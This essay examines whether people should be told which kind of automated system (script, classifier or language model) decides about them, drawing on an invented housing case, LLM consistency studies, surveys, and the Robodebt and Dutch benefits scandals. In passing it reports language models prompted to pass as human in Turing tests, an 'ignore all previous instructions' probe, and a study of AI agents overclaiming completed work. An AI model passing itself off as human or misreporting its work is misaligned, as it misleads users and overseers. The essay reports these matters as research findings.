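# Should people be told what kind of automated system is making decisions about them?

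## What kinds of automated system make decisions, and what could a person be told about them?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially influences. Such decisions affect who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or an online account. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales and recorded 213 systems, some still planned or on trial. Their uses ranged from renewing architects' registrations to classifying prison inmates. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that selects claims for staff to review. The claims are for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A month earlier, *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in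 Asylum Cases* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the British interior ministry faced a possible investigation into its use of AI on asylum claims.

Many laws require an organisation to give people notice that an automated system is involved. Few require it to say what kind of system, although automated systems vary a great deal. A rule-based script applies conditions that people wrote in advance. A statistical classifier is a model, fitted to past cases, that gives a new case a score or a category. A generative model, such as a large language model, produces new text or other content in response to an input. Type disclosure means telling a person which of these the organisation used.

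### One refusal, three routes

An invented case shows how the systems differ. A city pays a housing allowance to tenants whose monthly income is 1,500 or less. One applicant normally earns 1,480 a month but in March also received 600 owed from earlier months.

Suppose the housing office runs a rule-based script, in which someone has written the regulation as code. The script adds up everything the applicant received in the month and refuses the claim if the total exceeds 1,500. Here it adds 1,480 and 600, gets 2,080 and refuses. It will give the same result for the same figures unless someone edits the code. Its record is short and complete, listing the input figures, the condition that failed and the version of the rules. From that record, anyone can work out what would have changed the result. For instance, if the rules counted back payments in the months they were due, the total for March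 would be 1,480 and the claim would pass.

One script can easily contain both rules set by law and rules chosen by whoever wrote the code. The limit of 1,500 may come straight from a regulation, while the treatment of back payments may be the programmer's choice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a similar distinction. The directive does not cover software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, but it does cover software whose rules people developed with their own experience and judgement.

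Now suppose the office has bought a statistical classifier to find claims that look wrong. Its developers took old claims, each marked sound or suspect after a check, and ran a fitting procedure that searched for the weights under which the model best reproduces those marks. People chose the old claims, the facts to feed in and the cutoff. The procedure set the weights. This model uses two facts, each counted as 1 if true and 0 if not, namely whether the applicant's income jumped and whether the applicant recently moved house:

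$$z = -1.0 + 0.8\,(\text{income jump}) + 0.7\,(\text{recent move}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The second expression converts any value of z to a number between 0 and 1. The applicant had an income jump and moved recently, so z is 0.5 and p is 0.62. That is above the office's cutoff of 0.60, so the office refuses the claim as suspect. Either fact alone would have left p below the cutoff, at 0.45 for the income jump and 0.43 for the move.

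Unlike the script, the classifier doesn't use the limit of 1,500. It measures how closely this claim resembles past claims that turned out badly. If the model fits well, a score of 0.62 means that about 62 in every 100 past claims with these two features were suspect, but it is not a finding about this applicant. The same inputs give the same score until someone refits the model. The record holds the two facts, the weights, the score and the cutoff, so it shows how much each fact contributed. It doesn't show why moving house should count against a tenant, because nobody decided that it should and the weight only reflects a pattern in past claims.

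Some real systems use a larger version of the formula above. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that the three risk-scoring models disclosed by Cnaf, the French family-benefits agency, were all logistic regressions, the statistical name for this kind of formula. A version that Cnaf (2025) put before its ethics committee had 17 variables, including facts about the household, its resources and its benefits. Cnaf began using a new model at the start of 2026 and, for the first time, put the source code of its current model online. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group challenging the scoring in France's highest administrative court, welcomed the move towards openness in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) but maintains that the algorithm targets the most disadvantaged. Cnaf calls the model a statistical aid for targeting checks,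 so a high score there leads to an inspection of the file, whereas in the invented office it leads straight to a refusal.

Finally, suppose the office gives the file to a large language model, with a written instruction that summarises the rules and asks for a recommendation with a reason. The model processes the instruction and the file as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token; above zero, it sometimes picks less likely ones. On one run, it recommends refusal because March income was 2,080. On another, it recommends payment because the 600 was a one-off and regular income is below the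 limit. Both are reasonable readings of the file. The model recommends refusal in seven out of ten runs, but the office runs it only once for the applicant.

A language model's criteria come from its training, the office's instruction and the wording of the file. No written rule sets how much a one-off payment should count. A careful office can keep the instruction, the file, the model version, the settings and the finished text. However, the reason given in that text was generated token by token, just as the verdict was, and is not a record of the calculation. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that when language models checked whether instructions had been followed, their verdicts were consistent more than 99% of the time across repeated runs, but their written reasoning varied significantly.

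### Does the same file get the same answer?

Seven refusals in ten is an invented figure for a borderline file. How often a real system's answers vary between runs depends on how hard the question is. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 legal questions, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero. Every question came from a US appeals case on which the judges had split. Claude 3.5 named each party the winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the arguments, as two runs might differ over the back payment.

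Those models are now old. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 US federal judges, about which state's law should govern a claim after a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the legally correct result in every case, while the judges did so 52% of the time. But Posner and Saran's cases had a right answer by design, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme picked theirs because judges had disagreed about them. Newer models are probably steadier, but the two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions.

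Newer models still give inconsistent answers on some material. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under nominally identical conditions and made the same choice on 91.7% of them. The totals from the two runs were close, so a housing office that tracked only its monthly refusal rate would probably not notice the inconsistency. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers ten times each and reached the same verdict every time for 80% of 50 items. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) offers an explanation of why only some results change. Small numerical variations between runs have a significant effect when a token's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly any when it is near 0 or 1. An applicant with a steady income of 3,000 would most likely be refused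 ten times out of ten.

The nearest real counterpart to the housing office comes from St. Louis. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small language models rank homeless households there by vulnerability, using the households' answers to intake questionnaires. Each model ranked the same households twice. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. The city's existing points scores gave nearly the same order each time (above 0.98) when the researchers broke ties at random. Some of the models' inconsistency may come from the method, because the researchers built each ranking from only about 40% of the possible pairs of households, chosen at random. Larger models were consistent over ten runs when they only had to choose between two households.

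Generative models can be made repeatable. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. When the lab switched to inference code whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how the server groups requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. An office could therefore buy a generative system that always gives the same output for the same input.

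Wording could still affect its decisions. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite US consumer complaints in different styles, with instructions to preserve every fact, and then had three automated systems decide on a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites altered a fact, but decisions also varied among the rewrites that passed an independent check. All three systems nevertheless responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style. For the housing applicant, the 600 therefore matters far more than the phrasing of the letter about it, though the phrasing can tip a close case, which it cannot do with a script that reads two numbers from a form.

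### Where the kinds run together

The three-way division is rough in several places. Expert systems, which programmers began building in the 1960s and 1970s by writing down specialists' knowledge, may contain thousands of if-then rules. They belong with rule-based scripts because people wrote every condition, but the rules interact, and even their authors may be unable to predict the result in a given case. A claimant told that a large expert system is "a script with fixed rules" might wrongly think they could check its decision on paper, as they could with the income limit.

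At the other end, a small classifier can be simpler than most scripts. The housing model has only four possible inputs, and just one of them, an income jump together with a recent move, takes p above 0.60. The office could replace the formula with a single line of code that refuses applicants with both, and every applicant would get the same result as before. Whether that line counts as a classifier or a script depends on whether one looks at how it runs or at where its criteria came from. Conversely, the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that homelessness services in over a thousand North American communities have used, adds up answers into a score that looks just like a classifier's output, but a rubric fixed in advance sets the points.

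The boundary between classifiers and language models has also become less clear. Two of the systems that Priest tested were generative models restricted to choosing one of three labels. The other, called Jev, took in the same free text and returned a probability for each label, as a classifier does. Jev's output can also vary between runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave it the same grading questions five times. On one set of answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. So "same input, same output" describes scripts and conventional classifiers well enough, but not every system that produces a score.

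Hybrid systems, in which two or more kinds of system each handle part of one decision, are the hardest to label. The housing office could, for example, have a language model read the applicant's bank statement and fill in the field "income jump", pass the field to the classifier, and have a script compare the classifier's score with 0.60. If the language model treats the 600 as ordinary pay, the score is 0.62 and the claim fails. If it recognises a back payment and enters "no", the score is 0.43 and the claim goes through. Because the script performs the last step, the office could truthfully say that a fixed rule refused the applicant, although the result depended on how the language model read one line of the statement.

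Mixtures like this are in use, at least in research. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used ordinary code to work out which files an AI agent opened during a task and to label the complete runs. Only the 774 incomplete runs went to a language model, which judged whether the agent had been open about the gaps. Repeating that step eight times gave a unanimous verdict on 91.1% of these runs. In government, Weatherall and colleagues found that one system could use several technologies and that it was not always clear where a system started and ended, so they recorded systems as public servants defined them. Of the 99 state systems they could classify by technology, 45 involved structured decision-making, the category nearest to hand-written rules. One agency in the survey, the New South Wales prison service, was using a partly automated decision tree to classify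 inmates and planned to add predictive analytics, so a label written for that system in 2023 might soon have been out of date.

### Five things a person can be told

The kind of system is one of several things an organisation might tell people about. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building software that contains machine learning, distinguishes the existence of a model from how it works. It notes that people facing a loan or sentencing decision may not know whether humans, hand-specified algorithms, learned models or some combination produced it. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, lists six types of explanation, none of them devoted to the kind of system. Within each type, it distinguishes an account of the process from an account of the particular outcome. Human involvement comes under "responsibility" and the reasons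 for a decision under "rationale".

Five levels of disclosure are enough to avoid confusion. For each level, the wording on the right is what the fictional office might write if its classifier had refused the claim.

| What the person learns | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| That the office used automation | "Software took part in this decision." |
| What part a human played | "A caseworker saw the result and could have overruled it." |
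| Which kind of system it was | "The software was a statistical model fitted to past claims." |
| Its general logic | "The system looks at changes in income and address and flags any claim that scores above 0.60." |
| The reasons for this decision | "Your income rose in March and you moved recently. Together these gave a score of 0.62." |

A notice that a decision involved automation needs to state separately what people did, because their role can vary. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the British benefits department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), wrote in October 2026 that the department does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Her answer is compatible with a trial that IBTimes UK described four weeks later, in which a model selects claims for review and staff are said to make all the decisions. A claimant would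 need to be told about both the model and the staff to understand what had happened. The role of staff can also shrink while the software stays the same. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributed the view in the title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. California's privacy rules, which Winters, Cavello and Richardson set out in a collection of legal definitions, count a person as involved only if that person can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Paul Miller, the New South Wales ombudsman, argues that people whose interests a decision has materially affected are entitled to know what role automation played in it, as Cyber Daily reported.

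A system's general logic, which is the same for every applicant and could be published on a website, is also different from the reasons for the decision in one person's case. An early draft of Canadian guidance, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, made this distinction. It asked for a public description of the system's role and criteria, including the business rules, and a separate explanation to the affected person of how and why the decision was made.

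A person can sometimes infer the kind of system from these other disclosures. A full account of the logic usually reveals it, because anyone who reads about scores, weights and past claims will gather that a statistical model was used. A short account, such as "We consider your income and your housing history", fits the script, the classifier and the language model equally well. A stated reason, such as "Your income in March was too high", can be just as ambiguous. If the script produced it, it is the actual ground for refusal. If the language model did, it accompanied the verdict of one run, and three runs in ten would have come out the other way. For the classifier, it would be a misleading explanation of the 0.62 score, since the income limit played no part. An applicant who sees only that sentence can't tell which of these situations applies, and knowing the kind of system would at least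 narrow it down.

A good reply is that the explanation in that example is at fault, and an honest one would mention the score, or that another run might differ, without naming the technique. The name can also mislead, because the classifier above would treat every applicant exactly as a one-line script would. Some official definitions deliberately leave out the technique. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists rules-based systems, regression and neural nets together and ties the directive to the type of decision, whatever technology makes it.

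The question is whether naming the kind of system adds anything for a person who already knows that the organisation used automation, what part a human played, how the system works in general and why it led to this decision. In practice, many people know only that the organisation used automation, or don't know even that. The name might be more useful to them, or it might tell them very little on its own.

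## Can people tell a script, a classifier and a generative model apart?

Naming the kind of system would be of little use if people could recognise it themselves. Whether they can depends partly on what they see. Someone chatting with a bot can ask questions, rephrase them and compare the replies, but someone who receives a refusal letter sees only one text, which an office can print from the same template whichever system made the decision. In a conversation, the question is mostly whether the system is a script or a generative model, because classifiers are seldom used to hold conversations.

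### In a conversation

The closest evidence comes from Turing tests, in which people exchange text messages with a hidden partner and judge whether it is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) uses the format usually attributed to Alan Turing's 1950 paper. A judge chats with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then decides which is the person. Judges who can't tell them apart will pick the machine about half the time. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human partner, and analysed 1,023 games.

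One of the machines was ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that looks for patterns in a message and answers from templates. The others were language models. The researchers instructed all of the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and told some to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers later ran 15-minute games with 205 online workers. They used GPT-5 for these because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

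| System | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

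The script, ELIZA, did much worse than the models with a persona, but about as well as GPT-4o without one. GPT-4.5 without a persona was not significantly ahead of ELIZA in either group of judges. How human a system seems therefore depends heavily on its instructions as well as on what kind of system it is. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed as human between 6% and 50% of the time depending on its prompt, while ELIZA passed 22% of the time. A customer who assumes that a bot is a script because it is obviously a machine could easily be talking to a language model whose instructions don't make it seem human.

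Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like the polite modern assistant they apparently expected. They gave reasons such as "they were sarcastic" and "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges had noticed a real difference between a script and a language model but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted how well a judge did.

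Longer conversations may help people recognize a script. Among online workers, ELIZA passed as human in 27% of the five-minute games (73 games) and 17% of the 15-minute games (95 games). With so few games, the difference could be due to chance.

None of these judges had to say what kind of machine they were talking to. Someone who correctly identifies both ELIZA and GPT-4o as machines may not know which one follows a script. The experiment would be easy to adapt, yet no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to tell scripted bots from language-model bots. Researchers have mostly kept comparing machines with people. For example, in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts tried to pick out counselling transcripts in which a language model had played the therapist. They were right 56% of the time, and would have scored 67%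 by calling every transcript AI. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes the same gap in research on trust, much of which compares algorithms with humans even though users also compare AI systems with one another.

Without direct tests, we can only consider what clues a customer would have. Customers can often recognize a simple script because it sends a stock reply when a message matches none of its patterns, whereas a language model will usually produce something that fits the message. This clue fails with a hybrid system, in which a language model works out what the customer wants and a script then sends a reply that the company's lawyers approved. The stiff, identical wording suggests a script, but if the bot misunderstands a complaint, the language model is at fault. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when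 they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Customers trying to get a bank account unfrozen are unlikely to try either.

These results also bear on an exception in EU law, under which users don't have to be told they are dealing with AI if that is obvious. It is not obvious when the bot has been given the right persona.

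### In a decision letter

Someone reading a decision letter can't test how the system behaves, so they have to rely on prior beliefs and on whatever the office chose to write. Many readers don't suspect that AI might be involved. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and found that awareness was lowest for some of the systems most likely to affect people's income. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, and 24% of AI that assesses whether someone is likely to repay a loan, compared with 93% for driverless cars and 61% for large language models.

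In the United States, people seem more aware of AI in lending, but few believe they have encountered it themselves. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) of 4,073 adults, 52% said they believed AI helps to approve and reject credit applications, after learning that financial companies already use it. Only 16% said they had encountered AI in an automated credit decision, compared with 46% who had encountered it in a customer-service chatbot. Lack of awareness doesn't fully explain the lower figure, since not everyone has applied for credit recently, but applicants can't see a credit model as they can a chatbot.

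Consumer Reports asked about "AI" throughout, so even a correct "yes" doesn't show that a respondent recognised the kind of system. Customers could count either a menu-driven bot or a language model as AI. Similarly, 34% of respondents thought that financial companies had only recently started using AI, although lenders have used statistical scores for decades. Some of them may have been wrong about the history, while others may not think of a credit score as AI.

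A survey of how people think chatbots work comes closer to testing whether they can tell these kinds of system apart. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed data that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research collected from 2,301 US adults in August 2025. Asked what an AI system does when it answers a question, 28% correctly chose that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer. Asked how such systems learn to write, a third of all respondents said that programmers had written down the rules.

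About one in five respondents thought a generative model was a script. Including those who chose the database, two thirds thought the answer existed before anyone asked the question. Someone who believes that would expect the same question to get the same answer, and somebody to have checked it. Mishra worries that this belief leads to unwarranted trust. Counting the database answer as wrong may be a little harsh, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer. But they still compose the reply afterwards, so choosing the prewritten script is a mistake even for those chatbots.

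People's confidence doesn't match these results. In a March poll, 45% of US adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The two surveys used different samples and questions, so we can't tell how many people overrate their knowledge, but it is unlikely that both figures reflect a firm grasp of how the systems work.

Focus groups suggest where these beliefs come from. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) studied laypeople's folk theories of generative chatbots, the informal explanations that users form for themselves. Participants formed them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying the chatbots out and drawing analogies with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the chatbots. A benefits claimant who receives a letter can't try the system out, so only terms and analogies are left. If the letter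 mentions a "statistical model", the claimant will interpret the term using something familiar, perhaps an opinion poll or a school statistics lesson. Disclosing the type of system would therefore help people form a theory, but not necessarily a correct one.

Many people also have few words for these differences. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study of people who get information from both AI chatbots and news outlets, found that participants lacked clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and generate language. A person without that vocabulary might still notice that a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days, but someone who receives a single decision letter has no other answer to compare it with.

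### How organisations add to the confusion

A product's description is a poor guide to what it contains, because calling a product "AI" helps to sell it. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $225,000 over claims that it used machine learning on its clients' data to guide investments. The commission found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it advertised. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they had deceived customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they promoted as AI-powered.

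The buyers of a marketing service are mostly other businesses, which may pass on a false description of it. Suppose the housing office buys a "smart verification tool" from a supplier. The office has no access to the code, so it repeats the supplier's description in its letters. If the tool is a list of if-then rules, or a team of contractors reading files, the office will unknowingly misinform every applicant. Conversely, a supplier might use a routine update to add a language model that reads bank statements, while the office goes on describing the tool as a set of fixed rules.

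Nobody seems to have measured how often organisations are in this position. Weatherall and colleagues encountered unclear system boundaries in New South Wales, which is an indirect hint, since an office that is unsure where a system ends will have trouble saying what kind of system it is.

The people who write notices and guidance may share the public's misconceptions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that the same folk theories recur in scientific publishing, the media, users' reasoning and institutional guidance. It cites analyses that found metaphors of personhood in the way UNESCO's guidance on generative AI describes models' behaviour. Pollsters also blur the categories. Quinnipiac described AI to its respondents as technology that lets computers do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and making decisions, which would include a script that refuses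 a housing claim.

### Does it follow that organisations must tell them?

People's inability to recognise the kind of system obliges organisations to name it only if the difference matters to the people affected. People also can't tell which programming language a benefits system is written in, but no one thinks the office owes them that information. The kind of system could matter to people because they care about it, or because it should change what they do.

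The surveys suggest that people care mostly about kinds of disclosure other than the type of system. In the Consumer Reports survey, 74% strongly agreed that they want financial companies to tell them when AI is involved. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final call on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, so the human role evidently matters a great deal to them. In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 65% would be more comfortable with AI if there were procedures for appealing its decisions, and 61% if they were told how AI systems had made decisions about them. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* found overwhelming support for letting job applicants correct wrong personal information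 that an AI hiring tool relies on.

These findings can't show whether people care what kind of system is used, because the questions didn't offer that as an option. Some answers do suggest that people care more about the stakes than the technique. In the Consumer Reports survey of financial services, 71% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI that recommends films or shows, but only 20% with AI that approves or denies mortgages, though a company could use a statistical model for either job. Respondents were also divided on whether AI calls for special rules, with 43% wanting the same consumer protections whether or not AI is involved and 38% wanting more when it is.

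People can have an interest in a fact they have never thought to ask about, though. Suppose an applicant who believes that chatbots look up stored answers is refused on a language model's recommendation. She assumes that the office's computer checked her file against the rules and found her ineligible, so she doesn't ask anyone to look again. If three runs in ten would have favoured her, as in the invented case, her mistake could cost her the allowance. She has a strong claim to have it corrected. Telling her that the system is a "generative model" might not correct it, because many people think such a model works from a script or a database. A plain warning that another run might give a different result would address her mistake directly.

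For other applicants, the kind of system makes no practical difference. The housing office's small classifier and the one-line script that could replace it refuse the same people. If the office gave the same accurate reasons either way, an applicant who couldn't tell which it had used would lose nothing.

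## Do the three kinds go wrong in different ways?

The kind of system matters to an applicant if it affects which mistakes are likely, and therefore what is worth checking. In the housing case, all three systems refused the same tenant, but each refusal could be wrong for a different reason. The same mistake would also affect different people depending on which system made it.

| System | Typical mistake | Who else it affects | What could defeat the refusal |
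|---|---|---|---|
| Script | The rule is unlawful, or a figure fed into it is wrong | Everyone to whom the rule applies, or everyone with the same faulty data | The regulation, or a payslip |
| Classifier | A sound claim looks like past suspect ones | Other sound claimants with the same features | A correction to one of the features, or an objection to using them at all |
| Language model | The run gave a fact unusual weight, or the text contains an invented fact | Some applicants with similar files, in no clear pattern | A fresh decision, or the file itself |

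Suppose 1,000 tenants hand in identical files, each with a normal income of 1,480, a back payment of 600 and a recent move. The script refuses all of them. If the regulation requires the office to count back payments in the months they were due, all 1,000 refusals are wrong, and an argument that succeeds in one case should succeed in the others.

The classifier also refuses all 1,000 claims. If its score of 0.62 is accurate, about 620 of them are suspect and about 380 are sound. The 380 tenants with sound claims can't point to a miscalculation, because the model worked as its developers intended. They can most easily challenge the refusal by showing that an input was wrong. If the office's records treat a renumbered building as a new address, correcting them removes the "recent move", z falls to −0.2 and p to 0.45, and the claim passes. A tenant who did move has to make the harder argument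 that the regulation sets an income limit and doesn't mention moving house.

The language model refuses about 700 tenants and pays about 300. Since the files are identical, the office has treated hundreds of people wrongly whichever answer is correct, and an auditor comparing the files would find no difference between the two groups. Running the model three times on each file and taking the majority verdict would raise the refusals to about 784, because a majority vote favours the answer the model already gives more often. If the tenants should be paid, this would make the decisions more consistent but increase the number of mistakes.

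### Robodebt: one wrong rule for everyone

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule to look for overpaid social security benefits. The Department of Human Services ran it from about July 2015 to November 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) set out the procedure. The system took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared each share with what the person had reported earning in that fortnight. If the share was larger, the department asked the person to show that the report was correct. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

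A student might be on benefits and out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then earn 2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. That comes to 26,000 for the year, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The student correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system calculates 1,000 of undeclared income for each of those fortnights. Under the Social Security Act, entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in the fortnight, so that help would arrive when people had little or no income. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article whose author wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, notes that averaging suited students especially badly because the tax and academic years don't coincide. For someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, the average would have been correct.

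The mistake was therefore predictable, and government lawyers warned of it. According to the overview of the royal commission's report, reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. Some debts were also wrong because of faulty data. For example, when the system failed to match an employer's name across records, it could count the same earnings twice.

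The department opened the online system fully in September 2016 and began sending out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, put the final total at at least A$1.763 billion in debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

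By the end of 2016 the press had reported many plainly wrong debts, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme's business rules accurately captured the requirements of the law. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts, ruling that an average can't by itself prove what someone earned. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging in the others. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

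Two recipients took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person's income was steady. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone, and the court made a declaration to the same effect in one of the two cases.

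The government later refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a first class-action settlement. Documents revealed through the royal commission then led to a second settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, which SBS reported would go to about 125,000 registered claimants. People from whom the government took more than they owed can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or submit evidence for an individual assessment. Services Australia's page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the period for fixed payments will end in March 2027 and payments on individual assessments will start in mid-2028.

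The National Anti-Corruption Commission also investigated six people for corruption. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The commission found that one had intentionally misled officials during preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer either for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

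### The Dutch risk model: judged by resemblance

Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority, used a learned risk score from April 2013 to November 2019. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked. Staff gave the model thousands of applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. They also chose a set of indicators, such as income, the number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. The model then calculated which indicators separated the correct applications from the incorrect ones, which thresholds were useful, and how much weight each indicator should carry. For instance, a distance of more than 10 kilometres might raise the score if applications with long distances had more often contained errors.

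Every month, before payments went out, the model scored each draft award of housing and childcare benefit between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then reviewed by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Unlike the invented housing office, with its fixed cutoff of 0.60, Toeslagen could select a family one month and pass over an identical family the next because fewer reviewers were available.

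Staff updated the model with new examples, many of them applications the model had selected. This can distort a model, because it learns most about the people it already flags. However, Toeslagen also added some applications chosen at random.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, Toeslagen included it partly because of a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. A second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was meant to show how long they had been in the Netherlands, so it could still be linked to nationality even with the first indicator removed. Amnesty International's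 *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such a feature a proxy, because it looks neutral but may correlate with a protected characteristic.

Correcting one fact is enough to reverse the invented classifier's refusal, but it would seldom have worked in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) compared all benefit recipients with the roughly 79,000 whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019 and staff then reviewed. The selected people differed on many indicators at once, so someone who had scored differently on one of them would probably still have been in the highest-risk group. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Any of them could have had every field in their file confirmed as accurate and still have been unable to leave the group.

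Selection for review could delay payments even before anyone had found a mistake. New applicants could wait up to several months for their first payment, and existing recipients had to wait for any increase they had requested. Reviewers didn't know the score or why the model had picked the file. That may have kept a high score from prejudicing them, but it also meant they couldn't tell a parent what had caused the review. If a parent didn't send a document, or Toeslagen failed to record it properly, the office could wrongly cut the benefit. Until the end of 2019, staff also applied the law so strictly that they could stop and reclaim childcare benefit over a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution.

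It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of parents and caregivers to racial profiling built into the system's design. The ministry stressed that staff, never the model, decided whether anyone was entitled to a benefit. The figure of 79,000 doesn't settle the matter, because it covers housing as well as childcare benefit and counts reviews, some of which must have ended with the right result. The ministry had an interest in spreading the blame, but it conceded that it could not rule out bias in the model and that Toeslagen should never have used it in that form.

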